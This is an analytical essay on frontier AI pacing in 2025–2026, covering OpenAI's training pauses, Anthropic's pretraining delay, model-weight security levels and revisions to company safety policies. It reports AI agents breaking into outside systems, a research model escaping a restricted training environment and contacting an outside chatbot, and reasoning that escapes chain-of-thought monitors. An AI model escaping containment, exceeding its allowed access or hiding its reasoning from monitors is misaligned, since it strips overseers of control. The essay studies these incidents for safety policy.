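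4. If a serious alert looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

In July, by comparison, agents had been using their second message board for 11 days before OpenAI's security staff began to investigate.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but kept holding back some smaller experiments. The hold on the large run had lasted at most five and a half weeks, counting from July 20, when OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold may not have delayed the version OpenAI released on September 3.

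OpenAI restarted because it believed its safeguards had improved enough, not because the danger had turned out to be smaller than it feared. Four days later, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, after the model had built working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. A pause should end when safeguards have improved enough, provided they are as good as the developer thinks.

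OpenAI built a test based on the July break-in that gave models extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced this particular behavior, but weaker evidence about kinds of misbehavior the company had not yet seen.

Critics thought OpenAI had undone some of this work by releasing Astra. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) objected that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. He cited a comment by Greenblatt, who found that Astra could apparently solve difficult competition math problems without writing out any reasoning, while earlier models could solve only basic word problems without it. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning will miss any plan the model does not write down. OpenAI's system also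 examines internal activity and actions, but Astra's ability makes written reasoning, one of the system's main sources of evidence, less useful.

### September 20

OpenAI had to stop training again 23 days after restarting its largest run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

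The new monitors therefore worked, and OpenAI noticed the problem far sooner than in July, but the system that should have acted on the alert failed. The incident also suggests that OpenAI was too confident in August, when it decided that its training environments were secure enough to restart.

This time the pause covered training, testing and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI also permanently stopped training the model involved and planned to start a new run with better alignment training. It therefore lost at least some of the computing power it had already put into that model, which would not have happened with a delay alone.

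OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's later account, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. By that account, the pause began five days before the disclosure, though publicity may have influenced when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

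### From emergency stops to routine checks

During the September pause, OpenAI began to argue, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

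Such a rule would stop training unless someone could show that it was safe to continue, whereas in July training continued until someone found a reason to stop it. The rule would offer some protection against models that a developer underestimates. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in older industries.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes how the company rebuilt its training environments to work offline and then had its strongest models try to break out. The models found several kinds of weakness, including new paths to the internet. It is reassuring that OpenAI tested for these flaws itself, though less so because the rebuilt environments still had some.

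On November 18 OpenAI published its fullest account of these safeguards. EconoTimes' summary divides them into three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next:

- **Research:** Models train without live internet access. Monitors track everything that the most capable ones do, and the work stops automatically if a model reaches the internet.
- **Use by employees:** OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
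- **Public release:** OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside testers examine its most capable models.

Several of these measures address the summer's failures. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, whether or not the model seems dangerous. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction, though that doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of the most capable research models also stops, which should make another failure like the one on September 20 less likely.

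The second stage depends more on OpenAI's judgment. Once a model passes its tests, OpenAI gives it access to many of the things the company withheld during research, and relies on monitors to catch problems the tests missed. OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

### Anthropic slows down

Anthropic first slowed down after incidents involving its own agents. TechSpot reported that they had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organizations. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tests. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual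 work. This rule is better than a fixed-length pause because it ties the return to work to progress on security.

On November 30, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required higher standards of alignment and security than the company had at the time. The delay applied to the start of training, not to the release of a finished model.

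Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted Anthropic's training delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence for the caution hypothesis than any earlier training pause, because Anthropic acted before the model existed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company was prepared to postpone training further if necessary.

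Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it. The delay might set a developer back by less than six weeks, though, because researchers can keep improving their training methods while they wait. A run that starts in January could then produce a better model than one that started in November.

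Anthropic reduced this effect by also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and safety. Roger Dearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that a significant number of researchers were being moved off improving capabilities. That left fewer people working on the improvements that would let Anthropic catch up.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

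The 14-day wait is much longer than the 24-hour review that Anthropic held before its staff began using Mythos Preview widely, but it restricts only the new model's use in capabilities research, and researchers can continue that work with the previous model. If Anthropic trained a frontier model every three months, the newest model would be unavailable for this research about 15% of the time, but progress would slow by less than 15% because the older model could do some of the same work. Fourteen days is also a short time to study a model whose faults may appear only in long tasks, as the faults in OpenAI's model did.

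### Weeks instead of months

These slowdowns were far smaller than the pause requested in the 2023 letter, under which all developers would have stopped together for six months. In 2026, each company stopped part of its own work for a few weeks, and Axios wrote in September that "neither is stopping." Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quoted Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable," though Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

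OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning still took up about 25 of the 73 days between its discovery of the break-in and October 1. They did not cover exactly the same models, but for roughly a third of that period the company went without much of its most valuable training. The pauses did not stop it from releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet, between them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, called the slowdowns a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." He also thought companies were still not using the extra time to add serious preventive controls. OpenAI has since added several, including automatic shutdowns and offline training, so this criticism is less true than it was in September.

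Mowshowitz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Amodei has to assume that competent engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. If so, spending a few weeks on better security and monitoring may be worthwhile. But a six-week delay will do little to help, however carefully the company uses it, if researchers do not yet know how to align much more powerful models.

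Adler's demand for verification remains largely unmet. When OpenAI stops a run that has already begun, there are at least records of the run and staff who can confirm that it stopped. Anthropic had not published a date for its next pretraining run, so outsiders cannot tell whether the run would have begun in November or whether the company had enough computers ready. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic could check, and Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with them. But rivals deciding whether to match Anthropic's delay would still need to trust the evaluators' reports.

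## Has the protection of model weights kept pace?

Slower training and later releases protect the public only while the developer controls the model. A thief who copies the weights avoids the safeguards that run on the developer's computers and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot fix a stolen copy or take it back, and if the thief publishes it, anyone with enough computing power can use it.

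Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. In a report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, and put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. RAND also reported that at least one leading model, and possibly two, had already leaked.

### Five levels of security

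RAND interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff at frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It divided attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections it adds |
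|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard |
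| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the protections in SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the work could take years, so a developer has to start it before it has a dangerous model.

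A high security level is also easy to undermine. If a developer guards its main copy of the weights perfectly but leaves another on a less secure server, an attacker can steal that copy.

### Anthropic's upgrade for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made the best-documented security upgrade in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are separate from RAND's levels and set requirements for both security and public use. ASL-2 security was meant to stop opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 more sophisticated attackers without a state's resources.

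Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the stronger ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 while it was still testing whether the model needed them. A model needed them if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

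This fits the caution hypothesis well. Anthropic had seen smaller improvements in Sonnet 3.7 and began preparing before it knew that the next model would need more protection, not in response to a theft. Anthropic called the step precautionary, but it had less discretion than that suggests. By its own account, its policy required stronger protections whenever it had not shown that a model was far enough below a threshold.

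Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including the following:

- **Limits on outgoing data:** Anthropic began restricting how fast data could leave the systems that hold weights.
- **Approval by two people:** An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically.
- **Approved software only:** Company devices block programs that are not on an approved list.
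- **Stricter code review:** Some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews and a digital signature.

Limits on how fast data can leave a company's systems take advantage of the size of the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need about 23 days at one megabyte per second, giving the company much more time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary.

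Security and related jobs made up 5.2% of Anthropic's workforce, just inside the 5–10% that the standard anticipated. The company also acknowledged that its controls still had exceptions and workarounds, which it was working to reduce.

### The change eight days earlier

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The old version covered theft by employees and explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new one excluded all "sophisticated insiders," state-compromised or not. Anthropic defined these as people who have access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access.

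Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that theft of model weights was not a large part of the danger from amateurs seeking weapons, and that the main risks from AI able to do an entry-level researcher's job did not depend on theft. An amateur is indeed unlikely to recruit one of the few people who could steal the weights.

Critics thought the change was more serious. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analysis for his blog AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that the exclusion probably covered many employees. He presumed that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. He also pointed out that if many insiders could steal the weights, so could many outsiders, because an outsider can often hack an insider's account. RAND similarly noted that SL3's protection against insiders also helps against attackers who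 impersonate them.

Anthropic's stated reason does not fully answer these objections. An amateur could get the weights without stealing them if a more capable thief had sold or published them. Stein-Perlman wrote that companies avoided discussing this possibility.

The claim that Anthropic could not meet the old standard is plausible but unproven. The timing supports it, as does Anthropic's statement at the release of Opus 4 that it still had to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders. But outsiders do not know how many employees the exclusion covered, and those employees still needed a second person's approval to access the weights. That rule also makes a single hacked account less useful to a thief.

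Anthropic tightened its security a great deal but required less than it had promised. The ASL-3 upgrade is therefore good evidence that a capability jump can lead a developer to improve security, but weaker evidence that developers will keep to a standard they wrote in advance when it becomes expensive to meet.

The narrower standard is also disputed. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no safer than the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage, but the post argues that it probably could not stop a determined team at one of its own computing providers. Anthropic required these providers to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and protection against insiders. Such controls help against a rogue employee, but they offer less protection if a provider's management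 wants the weights. The disagreement is partly about whether the provider's staff count as "insiders." If they do, the standard would not require protection against some of them.

### What other developers claimed

Within about three months of Anthropic's release of Opus 4, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also acknowledged that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Each company therefore needed to stop extremists from misusing the model on its service and from getting a copy of the weights. Stein-Perlman compared the four companies' security claims in August 2025.

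| Company | First model concerned | Claim about security | Stein-Perlman's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Highly protected against most attackers, including organized cybercriminals and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but the insider exclusion is dubious |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Had reached SL2, as its own framework recommended | Believable, but too low |
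| xAI | Grok 4 | Could stop a motivated thief without state backing | Very implausible |

Stein-Perlman thought that models of this kind needed SL3 because criminals might steal and publish the weights. He found only DeepMind's claim fully credible, and by that standard it was an admission that its security was inadequate. The companies had reported similar dangers but promised very different levels of protection.

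Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI gave no substantive detail and did not name the attackers it could stop. DeepMind and xAI did not justify their claims. Anthropic named the attackers it had in mind and described many of its controls. This let critics find gaps in the plan, but they could not test whether the controls worked.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found a similar lack of information across more companies. It scored companies on how well their public disclosures showed they were keeping promises to the US government. Companies averaged 22.9% on protecting model weights, their lowest average for any commitment, and 34.4% on encouraging outsiders to report problems. By contrast, the eight companies with relevant products averaged 83.9% on helping people identify AI-generated content.

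A company with a low score might have good security but disclose little about it. The study acknowledges that full disclosure could weaken security by helping thieves. But a company can say which attackers it expects to stop, and publish an auditor's overall conclusion, without describing its defenses in detail. Anthropic's report on ASL-3 shows that a developer can disclose much more than most did.

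The companies' plans for more powerful models also differed. Only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights from states. DeepMind planned for at most SL4, and only once AI could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI had announced no plan for one. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all reserved the right to do less if competitors did not adopt similar protections.

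Stein-Perlman argued that if a rival can steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the model's developer has no secure lead and cannot safely spend time on precautions. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so poor security could make a developer less careful about everything else. But SL5 is so costly that Stein-Perlman thought even a safety-focused company should not adopt it alone, partly because less careful companies would pressure it to hurry.

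### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, someone found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an OpenAI conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the company used its own models to investigate and concluded that one of its engineers had planted the device a few days earlier. OpenAI fired the engineer and contacted the FBI, which arrested him on October 9.

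According to the criminal complaint, security footage showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no permission to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which recorded him checking behind the television. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, but the complaint did not explain what he wanted to do with any recordings. In November, the Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported that he had pleaded not guilty.

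OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. It said this while the FBI was still investigating, and the statement does not prove that nothing was taken.

A developer can lose much of its lead without losing its weights, because a rival that learns a valuable research insight could use it to build a stronger model of its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that someone can give away such an insight in a brief conversation or by letting another person see a screen. A recorder in a conference room could also capture an insight, but not weights, which are far too large to pass on in speech. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent these leaks.

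### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

The second case involved Cathedral, a security startup whose AI agents found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software. In May 2025, Anthropic listed attacks through suppliers among the main threats to its model weights.

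AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists what the agents reached, including meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and internal Slack messages. Some customers' contact and account details were also exposed. Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

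Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's weights, because attackers who got into its business systems did not reach them. But it is not known how hard Cathedral tried to go further, so the intrusion was not a full test of the defenses around the weights. A hostile group could also have used the pay records Cathedral found to help choose employees to bribe, and the private messages to help impersonate a colleague. RAND counts bribery and deception among the ways to steal weights.

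A startup's agents took less than 12 hours to break into a company that had made security a central part of its safety policy. At that speed, criminals with similar agents could try many more routes into a company than a small team of human hackers could.

### Stronger thieves and more valuable models

Developers protect weights better than they did in early 2025, at least judging by Anthropic's controls. OpenAI's move to offline training, which it made mainly to contain its own agents, should also make it harder to send weights out of its training systems. But AI makes attackers more capable, so security has to improve quickly just to provide the same protection.

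Assumptions about attackers can quickly become outdated. The ASL-3 standard excluded about ten non-state groups from the attackers it was meant to stop. These groups had state backing or comparable resources and could develop new kinds of attack using previously unknown software flaws. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws itself. If other groups get a model with these abilities, far more than ten could mount such attacks, even without a state's resources. A company that kept all its 2025 controls could then stop a smaller share of its likely attackers.

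Losing the weights has also become more dangerous. As Stein-Perlman read Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company was supposed to protect its weights against states by the time its AI could dramatically accelerate progress. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for such acceleration.

By then Anthropic had replaced the policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version required particular security measures at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if they were not ready. The February 2026 version instead relies on published safety goals and risk reports. Later in November, Anthropic decided that its security was not yet good enough for its next generation of models, which was one reason it delayed training.

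Protection against the most capable states is also still at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is only the first revision of a standard that would turn RAND's highest security level into requirements for AI data centers. Developers will need time to meet it, and they are already training models that states have strong reasons to steal.

So although the protection of model weights has improved since May 2025, it has probably fallen further behind the danger posed by a stolen model. The main uncertainty is how much developers have done without announcing it. OpenAI and DeepMind could have raised their security well above the levels they described in 2025, and the recording device and Cathedral's intrusion provide little evidence of whether they did.

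## Have written safety policies become stricter or looser?

Overall, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have loosened their rules about when they must stop and added rules about what they must study and disclose. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and one of the changes narrowed its security standard in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rewritten their frameworks less often.

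The table lists some of the most important changes to existing rules, with the nearest capability jump.

| Change | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Nearest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Repeat full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Repeat them after six months | Frequent testing left too little time for better tests | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one week later |
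| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | No such duty | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Track persuasion as a severe risk; keep the same safeguards whatever rivals do | Handle persuasion through terms of service; may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Focus on the risks that matter most | o3, one day later |
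| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Review safety before public release | Also review it before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | Internal use can be dangerous too | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, seven weeks earlier |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if required safeguards are not ready | Delay only under certain competitive conditions | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace | Mythos Preview, which staff began using widely the same day |
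| Anthropic, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold: "significant help" to dangerous groups | Ability to stand in for world-leading specialists | The old wording did not match the real danger | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two weeks later |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI research threshold: unclear whether steady overall progress could meet it | It cannot | Capture the start of rapid self-improvement | Claude Mythos 5, four weeks earlier |

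Most of these changes relaxed or narrowed a rule, although the caution hypothesis predicts stricter rules after a capability jump. Several of the same revisions also added requirements, so the policies did not get weaker in every respect. The timing of the changes alone proves little, because developers now release models so often that almost any date falls near a release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

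According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic originally promised to pause both development and deployment if the required protections were not ready. The 2023 version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company added a much wider exception. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this exception in a footnote, while its opening paragraph still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

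The October 2024 revision also loosened some rules and tightened others. Under the new version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more tests, rather than automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped a promise to protect its less dangerous models from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. But it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it began to require positive evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold. That last change led to the security upgrade for Claude Opus 4, one of the clearest cases of caution on record.

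The March 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic had promised to define its tests for the level after ASL-3 by the time it developed ASL-3 models, but it withdrew the promise seven weeks before releasing its first model under ASL-3 protections. Its explanation was reasonable, since a model can become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. But Anthropic could have defined the next threshold for each danger separately. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to decide what counted as too dangerous before it had such a model and a reason to release it.

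### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the general promise to pause with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally."

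Anthropic's recommendations can go well beyond its own plans. For a model that could stand in for the world's leading experts on biological weapons, it recommends security at about RAND's SL4, which should stop most operations by state-backed hackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, but it did not design ASL-3 to stop such hackers.

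Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
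- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's old policy required a pause unless a rival's behavior justified an exception. The new one requires a pause only when nobody can overtake Anthropic or when its competitors are careful too. Neither condition is met if a less careful rival is close behind, which is probably the most common situation in a race.

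In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This is a statement of intent, and nobody can show that the company failed to consider a pause.

### Is it useless to stop alone?

Anthropic's defense is that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. If one stops while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence policy. The public might then be less safe than if the careful company had kept going.

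Even Stein-Perlman, who has written some of the harshest assessments of Anthropic's policies, agreed that a careful company should not adopt the most expensive security measures alone. A company also has some reason to withdraw a promise it no longer expects to keep, because governments and rivals might otherwise make plans that depend on it.

However, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen." It gave up a demanding promise before anyone could see whether keeping it would do the harm it predicted. It did so on the day its staff began widely using Mythos Preview, its most dangerous model. One probably did not cause the other, since a policy rewrite of this size takes longer than a day.

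Every developer can defend itself by pointing to its competitors. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, Anthropic to OpenAI, and both to China. Max Tegmark responds that the companies helped create this problem by not pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. On this view, a promise to pause was valuable partly as a model for a law that could bind everyone. Anthropic says it wants third parties to enforce its recommendations across the industry, but it can no longer show lawmakers that it has accepted the rule itself.

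The defense is also a better argument against a long pause than a short one. A company that stops for two years will probably lose its lead while its rivals continue, but one that stops for a few weeks may keep most of its influence. In Gan's model of the race, when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, though by less. Anthropic could have promised a pause with a maximum length, but it instead replaced its promise of an open-ended pause with a promise that rarely applies.

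Anthropic's later conduct supports this objection. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's October filing for its stock market listing to mean that it would admit embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only with the rest of the industry. He also noted its claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run without waiting for anyone else, so it was evidently willing to do more alone than it had promised.

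### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, nine months after launching GPT-4. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarizes it as limiting development and deployment according to a model's risk. OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act alone. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower.

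Both before and after the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI could release a model that was dangerous without safeguards if it judged that the safeguards worked. The old framework rated risk with safeguards in place, so such a model could still be rated medium. Under the new one, OpenAI rates the model's abilities and then decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Fortune (2025) reported the revision as a clear loosening because OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, but this difference is partly a matter of wording.

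The clause about rivals was a more important change. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune described this as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

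These conditions make the clause better than a simple right to match competitors. But if each company keeps its protections slightly above those of the least careful one, standards can still fall far. OpenAI also judges whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, although outsiders know little about any company's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improved. OpenAI had already said in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, and in July it treated ChatGPT Agent as its first model with High capability in biology. The update thus clarified the rules for High models shortly before OpenAI needed them. This timing fits the caution hypothesis, but also the view that OpenAI wanted workable conditions for releasing such models.

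OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and reduced the main categories to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor for violations. These restrictions may deter campaigns that follow the rules, but they give OpenAI no reason to hold back a model that is extremely good at manipulating people.

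OpenAI kept a form of pause commitment for the most dangerous models. If a model reached the Critical threshold, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not written that standard. When Astra came close to the threshold in August 2026, OpenAI stopped work that lacked its new security controls and continued the rest.

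The pause rule therefore had an effect, but OpenAI could set the conditions for ending the pause while a valuable model was on hold. A standard written in 2025 would have been less detailed, since nobody had yet seen a model like Astra, but outsiders could more easily have compared it with what the company later did.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on August 19 that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. The company was responding to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, so the rewrite cannot tell us which of them mattered more. In November OpenAI was still rating new models against the High and Critical thresholds.

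### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, contained a weaker pause commitment, which the company could keep without pausing. If a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would pause its development or deployment, or take other measures such as more precise tests. In February 2025 DeepMind added that a company governance body had to approve the safety argument before it released a model that had reached a threshold. The company also wrote that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

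DeepMind's September 2025 safety policy was stricter than the previous version. It extended safety reviews to some internal use and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies moved in opposite directions despite having access to much of the same research, so more powerful models do not lead every developer to worry about the same risks.

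DeepMind's two thresholds for AI research have not yet constrained the company. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that DeepMind would report crossing one by the end of 2027.

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, days before an AI summit in Paris. Companies had promised at an earlier summit in Seoul to publish such policies by then, which explains the timing better than any capability jump does. Meta's promise to stop developing a model with critical risk was as clear as any in the industry, and it also said it would not release a model with high risk.

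But Meta also defined the danger narrowly. A model counted only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on Meta's list, such as the spread of a biological weapon. If another company's model already made the disaster possible, Meta's would no longer meet this definition. Although the definition didn't mention rivals, it had much of the same effect as OpenAI's clause about them.

### More to study and disclose

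The most valuable additions concern the period before release. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman wrote that the 2025 version addresses misalignment during internal use much better than the old one, which had a single sentence on alignment. But he found its proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. He also thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

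Anthropic went further in 2026 by requiring itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. If it determines between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and describe past decisions to use risky models internally.

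*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second of these documents (186 pages), reported that Anthropic had found a gap in its biology and chemistry classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. The document also included Claude's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, though a model's opinion of its own safety is weak evidence.

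In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be skeptical of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. A company that wanted only to look careful would probably not have disclosed an eleven-month failure.

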